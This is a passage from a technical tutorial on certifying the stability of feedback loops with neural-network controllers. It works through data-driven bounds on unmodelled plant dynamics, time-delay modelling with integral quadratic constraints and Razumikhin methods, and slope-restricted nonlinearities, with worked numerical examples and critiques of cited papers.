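A vibration mode at ω₀ = 40 rad/s with damping ratio ζ = 0.005 and static gain ε has a peak gain of ε/(2ζ) = 100ε, but the peak is only 2ζω₀ = 0.4 rad/s wide. A test grid with points every 2 rad/s, including 39 and 41 rad/s, shows gains of about 20ε and 19ε at those two points. In the one-neuron loop, |KS| is close to 3 at these frequencies. With ε = 0.01, the additive test should give 3 · 100 · 0.01 = 3, a clear failure. An engineer who reads the peak off the grid gets 3 · 20 · 0.01 = 0.6 and obtains a certificate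 for a set that does not contain the real plant.

Longer records would have revealed the peak. A record of T seconds resolves frequencies 2π/T rad/s apart. The 2 rad/s grid therefore corresponds to about 3 seconds of data, but this vibration takes 5 seconds to fall to 37% of its size. With 20-second records, the spacing is 0.31 rad/s, and at least one test frequency shows at least 78% of the peak. To choose the record length, the engineer again needs to know how slowly a hidden response can die out. At the 0.02-second time step of Yin and colleagues, the mode shrinks by a factor of only 0.996 per step, so the assumption |g_k| ≤ 0.9^k would have excluded it.

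When the response has a known length, that length limits how much the grid can miss between frequencies. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (Tu, Boczar and Recht, 2018) cites an error of order r/P for a response of r terms and P equally spaced frequencies. A 50-term response can change by up to 49 times its peak value per radian, so guaranteeing an error below 5% this way takes about 3,100 frequencies around the full circle, or half as many for a real-valued response.

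### Fitting a model to the residuals

Engineers may not be able to run sine-wave tests on a plant in service, but they usually have a record of its inputs and outputs. They run the nominal model on the recorded inputs, subtract its predictions from the measured outputs and fit a second model that predicts these residuals from the inputs. The bound on the unmodelled dynamics is the sum of the second model's gain, an allowance for noise in the fit and an allowance for the tail that the fit leaves out. With a fitted gain of 0.10, a noise allowance of 0.04 and the tail allowance of 0.052 from above, the bound is 0.192.

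For the noise allowance there are finite-sample results. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) starts from a least-squares estimate of the impulse response whose error shrinks as 1/√N in the amount of data N, and converts it into a bound on the H∞ norm, which is the gain of a linear time-invariant block. *Improved rates for prediction and identification of partially observed linear dynamical systems* (2020) bounds the part of the error E that comes from Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, over a stretch of L terms,

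‖E‖∞ ≤ K √L ‖Σ‖^½ ‖Φ‖ √(d_y + d_u + log(L/δ))

Here Σ is the noise covariance, Φ is the matrix that turns noise into estimation error, and d_y and d_u are the numbers of outputs and inputs. The constant K exists, but the result gives no value for it, so an engineer can see how the error scales but has no number to put into a certificate. *Stochastic Subspace Identification* (2012) computes a number at a chosen confidence level, assuming the record is long enough for a large-sample approximation to hold.

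These results treat everything that the linear model cannot explain as noise. As Ljung (2001) notes in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, standard linear identification gives a nominal model and a confidence region, but the region can be far too small if the plant is neither linear nor time-invariant. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that when structural errors dominate the noise, a model's observed variability is larger than its calculated variability. It recommends fitting the same model structure to records with different excitations and comparing the spread of the results with the spread the theory predicts. If the fits differ by more than predicted, the calculated region is not a sound basis for W.

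The fit needs to be most accurate at the frequencies where the loop tolerates the least model error. In the example, |T| exceeds 1 only below about 2.2 rad/s, so a small relative error there does more harm than a large one at 50 rad/s. Gevers's *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* therefore treats the design of the identification and validation procedures together with the robust stability of the resulting controller.

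### Set membership

Set-membership identification assumes a hard limit on the noise instead of a probability distribution, and keeps every model that fits the data within that limit. Suppose we model a plant as x(k+1) = a x(k) + e(k) with |e(k)| ≤ 0.1. If the state goes from 2 to 1.9 in one step, a must lie between 0.9 and 1.0. A second measured step, from 4 to 3.72, narrows the range to 0.905 to 0.955. If a third goes from 5 to 4.25, a must lie between 0.83 and 0.87, so no value fits all three steps. Either the noise limit is too small or the plant has dynamics that the one-state model omits.

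The result is a set that contains the true plant, provided the noise limit and the order are right. An analysis for uncertain coefficients can use this set as it is. *Guaranteed H∞ performance analysis and controller synthesis for interconnected linear systems* (2021) instead computes an upper bound on the gain directly from data, using 50 noisy samples of the inputs and states of a system whose true gain is 2.88. The bound is close at low noise and loosens as the noise increases, but it never falls below the true gain as long as the noise stays within its limit.

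Measurement errors are harder to handle than disturbances acting on the plant, because the unknown matrix A multiplies any error in the measured current state before it affects the prediction of the next state. The computation in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) therefore needs a certified upper bound on this effect for the true A, which the engineer is trying to find.

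If only some outputs are available, the set of models consistent with the data may be unbounded, and then it gives no bound on the unmodelled dynamics. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) checks for this by dividing the set into up to 2^(ℓp²) pieces, where p is the number of outputs and ℓ is the number of past values of each. Two outputs with four past values each give up to 65,536 pieces.

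*Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (2025) covers disturbances and measurement errors with one noise model, which can also limit the error at each instant or in each entry. This flexibility helps describe noise, but neglected dynamics still cannot be treated as noise with a fixed limit on e, because their effect grows with the signals in the loop.

### Model validation and falsification

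Model validation checks whether recorded data refute a proposed bound. Given a nominal model P, a recorded input u and a recorded output y, Smith and Doyle ask whether a Δ of gain at most one and a noise signal w of energy at most one can together reproduce y exactly. For a large class of models, a quadratic optimisation at each frequency gives a necessary condition for such a pair to exist. If the condition fails at any frequency, the data refute the model.

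Smith and Doyle themselves point out that validation is ambiguous, because an engineer can attribute the whole residual to either noise or Δ, and the record alone does not show which is right. Oomen and Bosgra (2008), in *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control*, trace this ambiguity to noise models that allow any signal below a size limit. Such a signal may follow the input perfectly, in which case real model error can be mistaken for noise.

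Their remedy is a periodic input. The plant's response repeats each period, so the variation between periods comes from the noise and gives its variance C at each frequency. A disk of radius √(½ C χ²) contains the noise with a chosen probability, where χ² is the quantile of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom at that probability. For 99% the radius is 2.15√C. This probability applies to each frequency separately. If the noise at different frequencies is independent, the probability that 100 such disks all contain the noise is only 37%. Raising that probability to 99% requires a radius of about 3.03√C.

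Larger inputs make model error easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose that at some frequency the plant's response differs from the model's by 0.25 per unit of input, the noise limit is 0.20, and the actual noise is zero.

| Input amplitude | Residual | Smallest error that explains it | Largest error that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

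Oomen and Bosgra compute the smallest error, which is the right number for refuting a proposed bound, but a certificate must cover the largest error. In this case, taking W from the smallest error after a weak test would give a value wrong by a factor of five. The input amplitude is also limited, because a large enough input saturates the actuator and the plant is no longer linear.

The standard problem allows only linear time-invariant Δ. *Model validation for nonlinear feedback systems* considers sampled models with nonlinear feedback and time-varying perturbations, a setting closer to a loop with a neural network.

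### Gain estimation from repeated experiments

The small-gain test uses only the gain of Δ, so identifying a whole model first seems wasteful. An engineer can instead search directly for the input that is amplified most. The engineer applies an input, records the output and plays it backwards as the next input. The new output is then reversed and rescaled to give the input for the next round. For a linear time-invariant block G with one input and one output, each round applies G\*G to the signal, where G\* is the adjoint of G, so the signal approaches the input with the largest gain. Tu and colleagues credit the time-reversal step to Wahlberg and colleagues.

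The saving turns out to be small. Tu and colleagues consider a response of r terms, N experiments with inputs of size at most M, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. In the worst case, the expected error of any method that fixes its inputs in advance is at least a constant times

(σ/M) √(r log r / N)

Fitting the whole impulse response by least squares already achieves this rate. If each input may depend on earlier results, the factor log r disappears from the lower bound. For r = 50, a method that matched this lower bound would need about a quarter as many experiments, up to constants, but no method was known to provably achieve this. In trials, the adaptive methods tested did not do significantly better than fitting a model and computing its gain.

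A more basic problem for certification is that the search approaches the true gain from below, since the amplification measured in each experiment is, apart from noise, at or below that gain. Turning the estimate into an upper bound requires the response length r, a confidence statement, and a separate assumption about the tail beyond r.

### Why learned controllers are harder

Data collected while a controller runs contain only the inputs that this controller produces. Suppose the one-neuron controller has kept the state near the origin, where u = −3x, and an engineer fits dx/dt = ax + bu to the record. The state decays as dx/dt = −2x, so every pair with a − 3b = −2 fits perfectly. The true pair a = 1, b = 1 is one of them and a = 7, b = 3 is another, and no amount of data recorded under this feedback can distinguish them. If retraining changes the feedback to u = −2x, the true plant gives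 dx/dt = −x and still converges, but the other plant gives dx/dt = x and diverges.

A new policy can also act at other frequencies. Smooth commands from the first policy never excite a vibration at 40 rad/s, but a faster policy may excite it all the time. The bound on Δ is a property of the plant and would carry over to any controller if it held for all inputs, but data from one policy support it only for inputs like that policy's. Adding a random probing signal to the command and testing the actuator on a bench both help cover other inputs.

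Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, gives an extreme example of a perfect fit that fails in use. The controller refits a model with one parameter θ after every step:

predicted y(t+1) = u − 2y b(y − θ), with b(z) = max(1 − 4|z|, 0)

The true value is θ = 0, the output starts at y = 1, there is no noise and the target is 0. Since b is zero unless its argument is below ¼ in absolute value, setting θ = y(t) changes the prediction only near the current output and fits every past step exactly. The model then predicts a next output of u − 2y, so the controller applies u = 2y to reach zero. On the real plant b is zero at these outputs, so the next output is 2y. The output doubles at every step, although each new model fits all the past data exactly. Li's stability theorem excludes this case by requiring the parameter to lie in a known bounded set, which is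 again a prior assumption.

Residuals may also depend on the state. The inertia of a robot arm changes with its posture, so tests in one posture are a poor guide to the residuals in another. *Nonlinear System Identification* advises that validation tests cover the full domain of interest. In a region-of-attraction proof, that domain is the certified region, whose size is unknown until the residuals have been bounded. The practical solution is to fix the tested range of states first, then shrink the certified region until it lies inside that range.

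### Certificates computed directly from data

Two recent methods certify the loop directly from recorded data, without a separate bound on the unmodelled dynamics. In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu consider a known network and a linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with unknown A and B. They assume that the matrix E of noise samples over the record satisfies E Q Eᵀ ≺ R for known Q and R, which limits the total noise energy. They then solve one semidefinite program for a matrix P and multipliers that prove stability for every pair (A, B) consistent with the record.

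They test the method on a simulated pendulum, using a network with two layers of 32 neurons and only three time steps of data. The certified region has an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it. The noise is very small, since its energy limit of 5 · 10⁻⁷ keeps each component below about 0.0007 throughout the record. The theorem requires a record of exactly n + m steps, for n states and m inputs, so more data cannot average the noise out. It also requires inputs rich enough to tell A from B, and Zhang and colleagues note that closed-loop data may not contain such inputs.

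The certificate does not cover neglected dynamics. If the pendulum is half a metre long, an actuator that delivers a torque of 0.1 newton-metres one step late causes an error of about 0.05 rad/s, 75 times the noise limit. Raising the limit to cover this error would not help, because the noise term describes only the recorded data, and a set of matrices, like an interval of coefficients, cannot represent an actuator lag.

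Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, allow nonlinear plants of the form dx/dt = A Z(x, u), where the functions in Z are known and only the matrix A is unknown. The record contains states, inputs and state derivatives. The derivative errors D satisfy DDᵀ ⪯ ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is a known matrix, not an uncertainty block. They train the controller together with a network V that must decrease along every trajectory of every plant consistent with the record. Outside a small ball around the target, the solver dReal searches for violations of this condition and proves that there are none. Inside the ball, they use a semidefinite program instead.

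With 50 samples and derivative errors of at most 0.01 per component, they certify a controller for a simulated pendulum. They report that more samples make the problem harder, though they could still certify stability with 1,000. Their limit on D has to allow for every sample being off by the full amount in the same direction, so errors don't average out as random noise would. Near the target, they find the largest curvature by dense sampling, which can miss a peak just as a frequency grid can, so this step is weaker than "certify" suggests.

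Hu and colleagues state that a mismatch in the matrix A is their only source of uncertainty, so their certificate does not cover neglected dynamics either. An engineer who expects a lag, a delay or a vibration has to add a Δ with its own bound and use an analysis like that of Yin and colleagues.

### When the plant model is itself a network

Many learned controllers are trained on a network that predicts the plant's next state. The unmodelled term is then the difference between the predicted and actual next states. Held-out data give the size of this error at the tested points, but bounding it between them requires a limit on how fast it can change. For example, if the error is at most 0.02 at tested states 0.1 apart, and its slope is at most 1, it can reach 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 halfway between them. The network's contribution to the slope can be computed from its weights, but the plant's contribution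 has to be assumed.

An error bound that does not shrink to zero at the target weakens the guarantee. If the one-neuron loop has an unknown extra term r with |r| ≤ 0.07, then near the origin dx/dt = −2x + r, so the state settles within about 0.035 of the target and may never reach it. To prove convergence, the engineer has to show that the error vanishes at the target and grows no faster than some multiple of |x|.

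Li builds the constant part into the bound. The unmodelled term η satisfies

|η| ≤ δ (1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖)

where Y and U hold recent outputs and inputs, so η may have memory. An adaptive controller that refits its model at every step keeps the average signal energy bounded for all δ up to some δ₀. The average squared tracking error ends up within C δ^(4/(d+2)) of the noise variance, where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For a network with 1,000 parameters the exponent is 0.004, and cutting δ by a factor of 100 lowers this term by only 2%. The theorem is informative for small models, but for networks of ordinary size it promises boundedness and little about accuracy.

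A larger network may fit the plant better and so reduce δ, but it can also be more sensitive to changes in its inputs and parameters, which reduces the δ₀ that the loop tolerates. Li leaves open how these effects balance. The safest way to find missing memory is to look for pairs of records with the same state and command but different next states. If the next states differ by more than the noise, no network whose only inputs are the current state and command can account for the difference, and the remaining error belongs in a Δ with memory.

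### What a defensible record of the bound contains

Anyone judging a certificate needs to be able to challenge the bound it relies on. For the motor in the one-neuron loop, a record with invented numbers might read as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The motor's relative error stays below the size of W = (0.05s + 0.1)/(0.05s + 1) at every frequency |
| Class of Δ | Linear and time-invariant; a separate model covers saturation |
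| Tests | Twelve motors on a bench, 0.3 to 60 rad/s in steps of 0.3 rad/s, three amplitudes |
| Range | Commands up to 3, temperatures from 10 to 40 °C |
| Noise | Measured from 20 repeated periods; 99% confidence over all frequencies together |
| Assumption | Every hidden vibration falls to 37% of its size within 5 seconds |
| Evidence for it | Strike tests on the mounted motor; damping data for the coupling |
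| Attempts to refute | Four motors kept out of the fit, driven with commands recorded from the trained network |
| Grounds for revision | A new network, motor type or mounting |

The assumption should be stated on its own line because the tests alone cannot support it and a reader with different experience may dispute it. The record should include the raw data so that a sceptic can rerun the computation with a slower decay rate or a wider noise limit and check whether W still holds.

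To keep checking the bound after the plant enters service, Smith and Doyle propose recomputing the smallest Δ that explains the data while the controller runs. A slow rise in its gain suggests wear, and a sudden jump suggests a fault. Once the gain exceeds one, the plant is outside the modelled set and the certificate no longer applies. Hardware tests of the finished loop can expose the same failure earlier.

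## How to model time delays

A delay reproduces its input unchanged, τ seconds late. Only the number τ is uncertain, whereas most unmodelled dynamics could take many forms. A certificate that uses this knowledge can cover longer delays than one that treats the delay as an arbitrary error. With a late command, the one-neuron loop becomes

dx/dt = x(t) − 3 tanh(x(t − τ))

### Where delay arises and how to measure it

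*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) lists sensing, computation and transmission as sources of delay. Digital control adds another, because the actuator holds each command until the next one arrives. The ranges below are invented examples for a controller that runs 50 times a second.

| Source | Cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
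| Sensing | Exposure, filtering, conversion | 12 to 15 ms |
| Network inference | Forward pass, waiting for a shared processor | 8 to 14 ms |
| Communication | Bus or radio link | 2 to 9 ms |
| Sample-and-hold | Waiting for the next command | 0 to 20 ms |

The total delay lies between 22 and 58 ms. To measure it, engineers timestamp each sensor reading, pass the timestamp along with the data, and log the age of the reading behind the current command. This requires synchronised clocks. Timestamps miss delays inside the devices, so an end-to-end test is a useful check. For example, engineers can flash a light at the camera and time how long the motor current takes to change.

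The delay bound has to cover the longest delay that can occur, which may be longer than any delay recorded in a log. For example, a single lost message makes the actuator hold its old command for another 20 ms.

Using an average delay in the model can make an unstable loop appear stable, even when the timing is regular. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) describes sampling as a time-dependent delay in which the command's age rises from zero to the sampling period h, then drops back to zero. A common shortcut replaces this sawtooth with its average, a constant delay of h/2. In the one-neuron loop near the origin, the state after one period is exactly (3 − 2eʰ) times the state before it, so the loop is stable for h below ln 2, or 0.693 s. The limit calculated with the constant delay is 0.87 s, which is too high.

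### What a delay certificate can cover

If an engineer knows a delay exactly, it belongs in the nominal plant. If the engineer knows only a range, the shortest delay can go into the nominal plant and the remaining delay into the uncertainty block. In the example above, the remaining delay is between 0 and 36 ms.

The uncertain part of the delay may be constant or may vary while the loop runs, and a certificate for constant delays does not cover varying ones. A delay-dependent certificate holds for delays up to a stated limit τ̄, while a delay-independent certificate holds for delays of any length, a requirement few loops can satisfy.

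### The true limit for a constant delay

Near the origin the example loop is dx/dt = x(t) − 3x(t − τ). At the limit of stability this equation has a solution e^(jωt) that neither grows nor decays. Substituting it gives

3e^(−jωτ) = 1 − jω

The magnitudes on both sides agree only if 9 = 1 + ω², so ω = √8. The real parts then require 3 cos(ωτ) = 1, so

τ = arccos(1/3)/√8 ≈ 0.435 s

The numerator is the loop's phase margin of 70.5°, expressed in radians.

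*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) gives the general formula for the largest delay τ that a plant dx/dt = ρx can tolerate under feedback κx(t − τ), where κ < −ρ < 0. The limit is arccos(−ρ/κ)/√(κ² − ρ²), which falls as the feedback gets stronger. With ρ = 1, the limit is 0.148 s for a gain of 10 and 0.752 s for a gain of 1.5. However, a weaker controller has a smaller region of attraction. No constant gain stabilizes the plant when the delay is 1/ρ, which is 1 s here.

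For longer delays, Kunisch and Rodrigues give the controller a prediction of the state at time t + τ, computed from the commands sent but not yet applied and an estimate of the current state. The prediction requires a known delay.

The limit of 0.435 s and the certified limits derived next are for the linearised loop. At τ = 0.43 the nonlinear loop with tanh converges from states close enough to zero, but the calculation does not determine how close they must be, so it gives no region of attraction.

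### The delay as an error with a known shape

A certificate for a network needs a description of the delay that fits into an uncertainty block. The standard step is to write the delayed command as the undelayed command plus an error:

u(t − τ) = u(t) + q(t)

For a sine wave of frequency ω, the error is e^(−jωτ) − 1 times the command, with magnitude 2|sin(ωτ/2)|. This is a multiplicative error, so with T = 3/(s + 2) the small-gain test requires

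2|sin(ωτ/2)| · 3/√(ω² + 4) < 1 at every ω

The simplest bound on the error is ωτ, because |sin z| ≤ |z|. The left side is then at most 3ωτ/√(ω² + 4), which approaches 3τ as ω grows. The test therefore certifies delays below 1/3 s.

This bound keeps growing with frequency, but two sine waves of equal amplitude differ by at most twice that amplitude. Above √32 ≈ 5.7 rad/s, |T| is below 1/2, so no delay error there can violate the test. Using the exact magnitude of the delay error instead of the bound raises the certified delay to 0.420 s, with the worst frequency near 3.75 rad/s.

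A certificate has to cover every delay up to τ̄, which needs care at high frequencies. At ω = 2π/τ̄ a delay of τ̄ shifts the sine wave by a full period and causes no error at all, while a delay half as long causes the largest possible error. The covering weight therefore follows 2 sin(ωτ̄/2) up to ω = π/τ̄ and stays at 2 above that. The usual software also needs a rational function. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* uses

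φ(s) = 2 (s²τ² + 3.5sτ + 10⁻⁶) / (s²τ² + 4.5sτ + 7.1)

with τ = τ̄. With these printed coefficients, the weight falls up to 1.4% short of the delay error when ωτ is below about 0.92, so strictly it does not cover the delay. Multiplying it by 1.015 closes the gap. In the example the corrected weight certifies 0.41 s, so the rational approximation costs about a hundredth of a second.

Phase information closes the remaining distance to 0.435 s. The magnitude bound allows errors of every phase, but e^(−jωτ) always has magnitude 1, so the true error lies on a circle of radius 1 around −1. The corresponding quadratic constraint, for a command v and an error w, is

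|v + w|² ≤ |v|² at every frequency

The example loop can lose stability only if the error equals −1/T = −(2 + jω)/3 at some frequency. Above √8 rad/s this point lies outside the circle, so the phase constraint excludes it for any τ. At lower frequencies the magnitude bound excludes it if τ is below arccos(1/3)/√8, so the two constraints together give the exact delay limit.

| Information about the delay error | Certified constant delay |
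|---|---|
| Magnitude at most ωτ | 0.333 s |
| Corrected rational weight φ | 0.41 s |
| Exact magnitude | 0.420 s |
| Exact magnitude and phase circle | 0.435 s |

Combining two such constraints is lossless at each frequency, but combining three or more may not be. The overview also warns that the smallest circle around the error does not always give the best certificate, and recommends supplying many constraints and letting the solver weight them.

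The same block can be combined with other uncertainties. Rantzer's servo example has both an uncertain delay and a monotone friction force. His code sets up a semidefinite program with 62 unknowns and returns a gain of 4.71 for the loop.

### Storing past commands as states

In discrete time a delay of d whole samples needs no error block. The plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k − d) becomes an ordinary plant without delay if its state also contains the last d commands:

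z(k) = (x(k), u(k−1), …, u(k−d))

At each step, every stored command moves one place along and the oldest reaches the plant. This model is exact for any fixed delay d.

Sampling the example every 0.1 s gives x(k+1) = 1.105x(k) + 0.105u(k − d). With u = −3x, the loop is stable for d up to 3 and unstable from d = 4. With fractional delays allowed, the limit would be about 3.85 samples. Adding half a sample for the hold gives 4.35 samples, or 0.435 s again, so the averaging shortcut works well at this sampling rate.

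Each stored copy of the command enlarges the matrix P that the solver has to find. A delay of 0.5 s needs 5 copies at ten samples per second and 500 at a thousand. The error-block description adds only the few states of its filter.

### Why a switching delay needs its own proof

Showing that the loop is stable for each constant delay of d = 0, 1, 2 and 3 samples does not prove that it stays stable when the delay varies within that range during operation. *Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* (2025) points out that varying delays can destabilise a system that is stable for every corresponding constant delay, and models a varying delay as switching between constant-delay systems.

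The linearised example also behaves this way. Every constant delay up to 0.43 s leaves it stable, but the following pattern, which never exceeds 0.43 s, does not:

1. The state is at a peak, x = 1. For the next 0.43 s the controller keeps using this reading, so the delay grows from 0 to 0.43 s.
2. The delay stays at 0.43 s until the state reaches its lowest point, −1.018, about 0.95 s after the peak.
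3. The delay drops to zero, and the pattern repeats with the signs reversed.

Each swing is 1.8% larger than the one before. The first step could happen in practice if a network connection stalls and the controller reuses its last measurement.

For each fixed delay there may be a function V that falls at every step, but a step that lowers one delay's V can raise another's. One remedy is to find a single matrix P with

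A_dᵀ P A_d ≺ P for every d from 0 to D

where A_d is the closed-loop matrix for a delay of d samples, written on a common state that stores D commands. The same V = zᵀPz then falls however the delay switches. *Systems with both constant and time-varying delays* (2022) also treats the delay as a switching signal, but extends criteria that combine several functions, which is less restrictive than a single P.

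Variation can also help the loop tolerate longer delays. In the example, the sawtooth delay of a sampled controller reaches 0.693 s before the loop fails, well above the limit of 0.435 s for a constant delay. An engineer who knows how the delay varies should model that variation instead of keeping only the maximum.

### Constraints for varying delays

A varying delay has no frequency response, but the 0.333 s limit still holds for it. The error q is minus the change in the command over the last τ(t) seconds:

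q(t) = −∫ u̇(s) ds, from t − τ(t) to t

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |q(t)|² is at most τ̄ times the integral of |u̇|² over the last τ̄ seconds. Integrating over time gives ‖q‖ ≤ τ̄‖u̇‖ if the signals are zero before the start. In the example, the gain from q to u̇ is the peak of |sT|, which is 3, so the loop is stable whenever 3τ̄ < 1. The bound holds however fast the delay changes, so although it is the crudest of the bounds for constant delays, it covers the largest class of delays.

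Knowing the rate of change recovers part of the loss. Suppose |dτ/dt| ≤ r with r below 1. While the delay grows at rate r, the delayed signal replays the original at the slower speed 1 − r, which stretches it in time and raises its energy. The delay's gain is then at most 1/√(1 − r), and the phase circle grows to this radius. Unlike the circle for a constant delay, it constrains only the integral over all frequencies, so the combination below uses the same mixture of constraints at every frequency. Combining it with the bound ‖q‖ ≤ τ̄‖u̇‖ certifies the example for

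τ̄ < ⅓ √(1 + 4/(8 + 9r/(1 − r)))

This gives 0.401 s for r = 0.1 and 0.370 s for r = 0.5, and approaches 0.333 s as r approaches 1. The improvement does not apply to the sawtooth delay of a sampled controller, because that delay grows at a rate of exactly 1 and then jumps.

### Certificates that hold for every delay

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, certify loops of the form

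dx/dt = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ))

for every constant τ, where Φ is the network. Their method is for positive systems, whose states never become negative if they start non-negative. Concentrations and queue lengths are examples. The theorem needs a sector bound γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y on the network's output for measurements y = Cx in a box, and three properties of the matrices:

- B, C and the off-diagonal entries of A₀ are non-negative.
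- Every entry of A₁ + Bγ₁C is non-negative.
- All eigenvalues of H = A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C have negative real parts.

The first two properties keep the state non-negative, so a weighted sum vᵀx with positive weights can measure its distance from zero. The proof adds to this sum the integral of a second weighted sum over the last τ seconds. The delayed terms cancel in the derivative of the total, and that derivative is negative for every τ.

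To obtain the sector, Montazeri and Siami first compute the range of each neuron's input by passing the box of measurements through the network. They then find a local sector for each activation function over that range and multiply these bounds through the layers. In their example, a network trained to imitate a PID controller satisfies −3y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ −2.44y for y between 0 and 4.5.

The plant in the example has three states. Every row of A₀ sums to −5, every entry of A₁ is 3, and B and C contain only ones. Without control, the delayed term makes the plant unstable. The network receives the sum of the states, with the same delay, and cancels most of the delayed term. At the lower end of the sector, the entries of A₁ + Bγ₁C are 3 − 3 = 0, so any stronger control would violate the second property. When the entries of A₀ and A₁ may each be up to 0.5 larger, the largest eigenvalue of H is −0.32.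 For this uncertain plant, the network's gain must lie between 2.33 and 3.

Montazeri and Siami simulated the plant without uncertainty for delays of 0.2, 2, 8 and 16 s, with 100 random histories each, and report results that agree with the theorem. Some histories were negative, which the theorem does not cover. They also simulated five random combinations of plant and delay, with delays between 0.2 and 3 s. The sector bound holds only while y stays between 0 and 4.5, and they refer to earlier work for calculating a region of attraction. They nevertheless state in the theorem for the uncertain plant that stability is global, which does not follow from a local sector bound.

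Checking the conditions took about 0.00005 s, while an IQC test took 2.22 s for one configuration and failed on another. This comparison is weak evidence against IQCs because the delay constraint, as printed, requires only that a sum of squares be non-negative. Any signals satisfy it, so it contains no information about the delay, and the matrix inequality built on it has no solution for any loop. With the opposite sign, the constraint would describe the delay exactly.

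The method is fast, but it applies only to a narrow class of plants. If a delay is very long, the controller responds too late to stop an unstable plant's state from growing, so the undelayed part of the plant must be stable on its own. The three properties above imply that A₀ is stable. The one-neuron loop has A₀ = 1 and A₁ = 0, so it fails this requirement. The second property would also require the controller gain γ₁ to be at least zero, which pushes the state away from the target.

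### Lyapunov–Razumikhin certificates

The Lyapunov–Razumikhin method uses a function V of the current state alone. V has to fall only when it is close to or above its largest recent value. Otherwise it may rise, but in continuous time it would have to reach its recent maximum before passing it, and at that point it has to fall.

For the one-neuron loop this can be done by hand, including the tanh. Suppose |x| has not exceeded m over the last 2τ seconds and x(t) = m. During the last τ seconds the state changed at a rate of at most m + 3 tanh(m), so the delayed reading is within τ(m + 3 tanh(m)) of m. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so

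dx/dt ≤ m − 3 tanh(m) + 3τ(m + 3 tanh(m))

The right-hand side is negative if tanh(m)/m > (1 + 3τ)/(3 − 9τ). For small m, this requires τ below 1/6 s. That is half the limit from the integral bound, but the argument also gives a region of attraction and covers delays that vary between 0 and τ. For delays up to 0.1 s, the state converges to the target if it has stayed within 1.44 of it for 0.2 s under the controller. With no delay, the condition gives the exact region of attraction, which extends 2.98 from the target.

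Zhou and colleagues train neural networks to serve as V for groups of interacting agents, such as vehicles in a platoon. Each agent i has its own function V_i. Its condition is an implication: if no V_j of the agent or its neighbours exceeded p · V_i(k) during the last τ_max steps, with p > 1, then

V_i(k+1) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j(k) + ψ‖d_i(k)‖

Here d_i is an outside disturbance, and each agent's coefficients γ_ij add up to less than 1. The aim is a bound on the state that does not loosen as agents are added. Only messages between agents are delayed. Each agent measures its own state and applies its own command without delay, so the method does not cover a loop like the one-neuron example.

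Zhou and colleagues verify the condition on a grid of possible histories. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply V and the dynamics can change, determines how much margin each grid point needs for the condition to also hold between points. They restrict the grid to histories that the system can reach, and near the target they check the inequality without the "if" part. They add any violations to the training data.

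The tests covered platoons, drone formations and microgrids. With delays of up to one step, verification took about as long for 50 vehicles (377 s) as for 10 (385 s), because agents with the same structure can share a certificate. Without this sharing, it took 4,753 s for 10 vehicles and exceeded the five-hour limit for 50. These runs assumed no disturbances, and the reachable histories came from simulations. In separate tests with disturbances, the new controller's tracking error was about 20% lower than the original controller's for the platoon, but less than 0.05% lower for the drones.

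The stability theorem behind these results is wrong as stated. In discrete time V can jump past its recent maximum in a single step, and the condition does not restrict V at all when the "if" part fails. Take two agents that each receive the other's state one step late:

x_i(k+1) = 2 max(|x_j(k−1)| − p|x_i(k)|, 0), with V_i = |x_i|

Whenever the "if" part holds, the next state is zero, so the condition is satisfied. But if both agents have 1 and 0 as their first two states, their states continue 2, 0, 4, 0, 8 and grow without bound, even without a disturbance.

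The reported settings are also inconsistent with the theorem. With p = 1.01, its formula gives a decay factor of at least 0.995 per step, but the experiments use 0.95. Over the 50 verified steps, the bound would shrink by at most 22%, not by the factor of 13 that 0.95 implies.

A condition without the "if" part avoids the jump. If V(k+1) is at most (1 − ε) times the largest value of V over the current and last τ_max steps, that largest value is multiplied by at most 1 − ε every τ_max + 1 steps. A trained V would have to meet this stricter requirement on every history in the certified region.

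## How to model slope-restricted nonlinearities in the plant and the network

A saturating actuator and a tanh neuron both have no memory and have slopes between 0 and 1, so the same inequalities describe both. Control theorists call a linear block in feedback with such functions a Lur'e system. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) traces the study of these loops to the early 1940s. *Strengthened Circle Popov* notes that several kinds of feedback loop containing a neural network fit this form once the activation functions are stacked into one vector.

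Engineers rarely know a plant's friction curve or saturation limit exactly, so bounding these functions with an inequality covers real variation between machines. The network's activation functions, however, are known exactly. Replacing tanh with an inequality makes the search for a certificate convex, but it adds no robustness, and any looseness in the inequality only makes the analysis more conservative.

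### Sector and slope

Suppose the ratio w/v of a function's output to its input always lies between α and β. Then w − αv and βv − w never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. This is the sector inequality used above. The slope inequality applies the same reasoning to two points on the graph. If Δv and Δw are the differences between their inputs and outputs, and every slope lies between m and L, then

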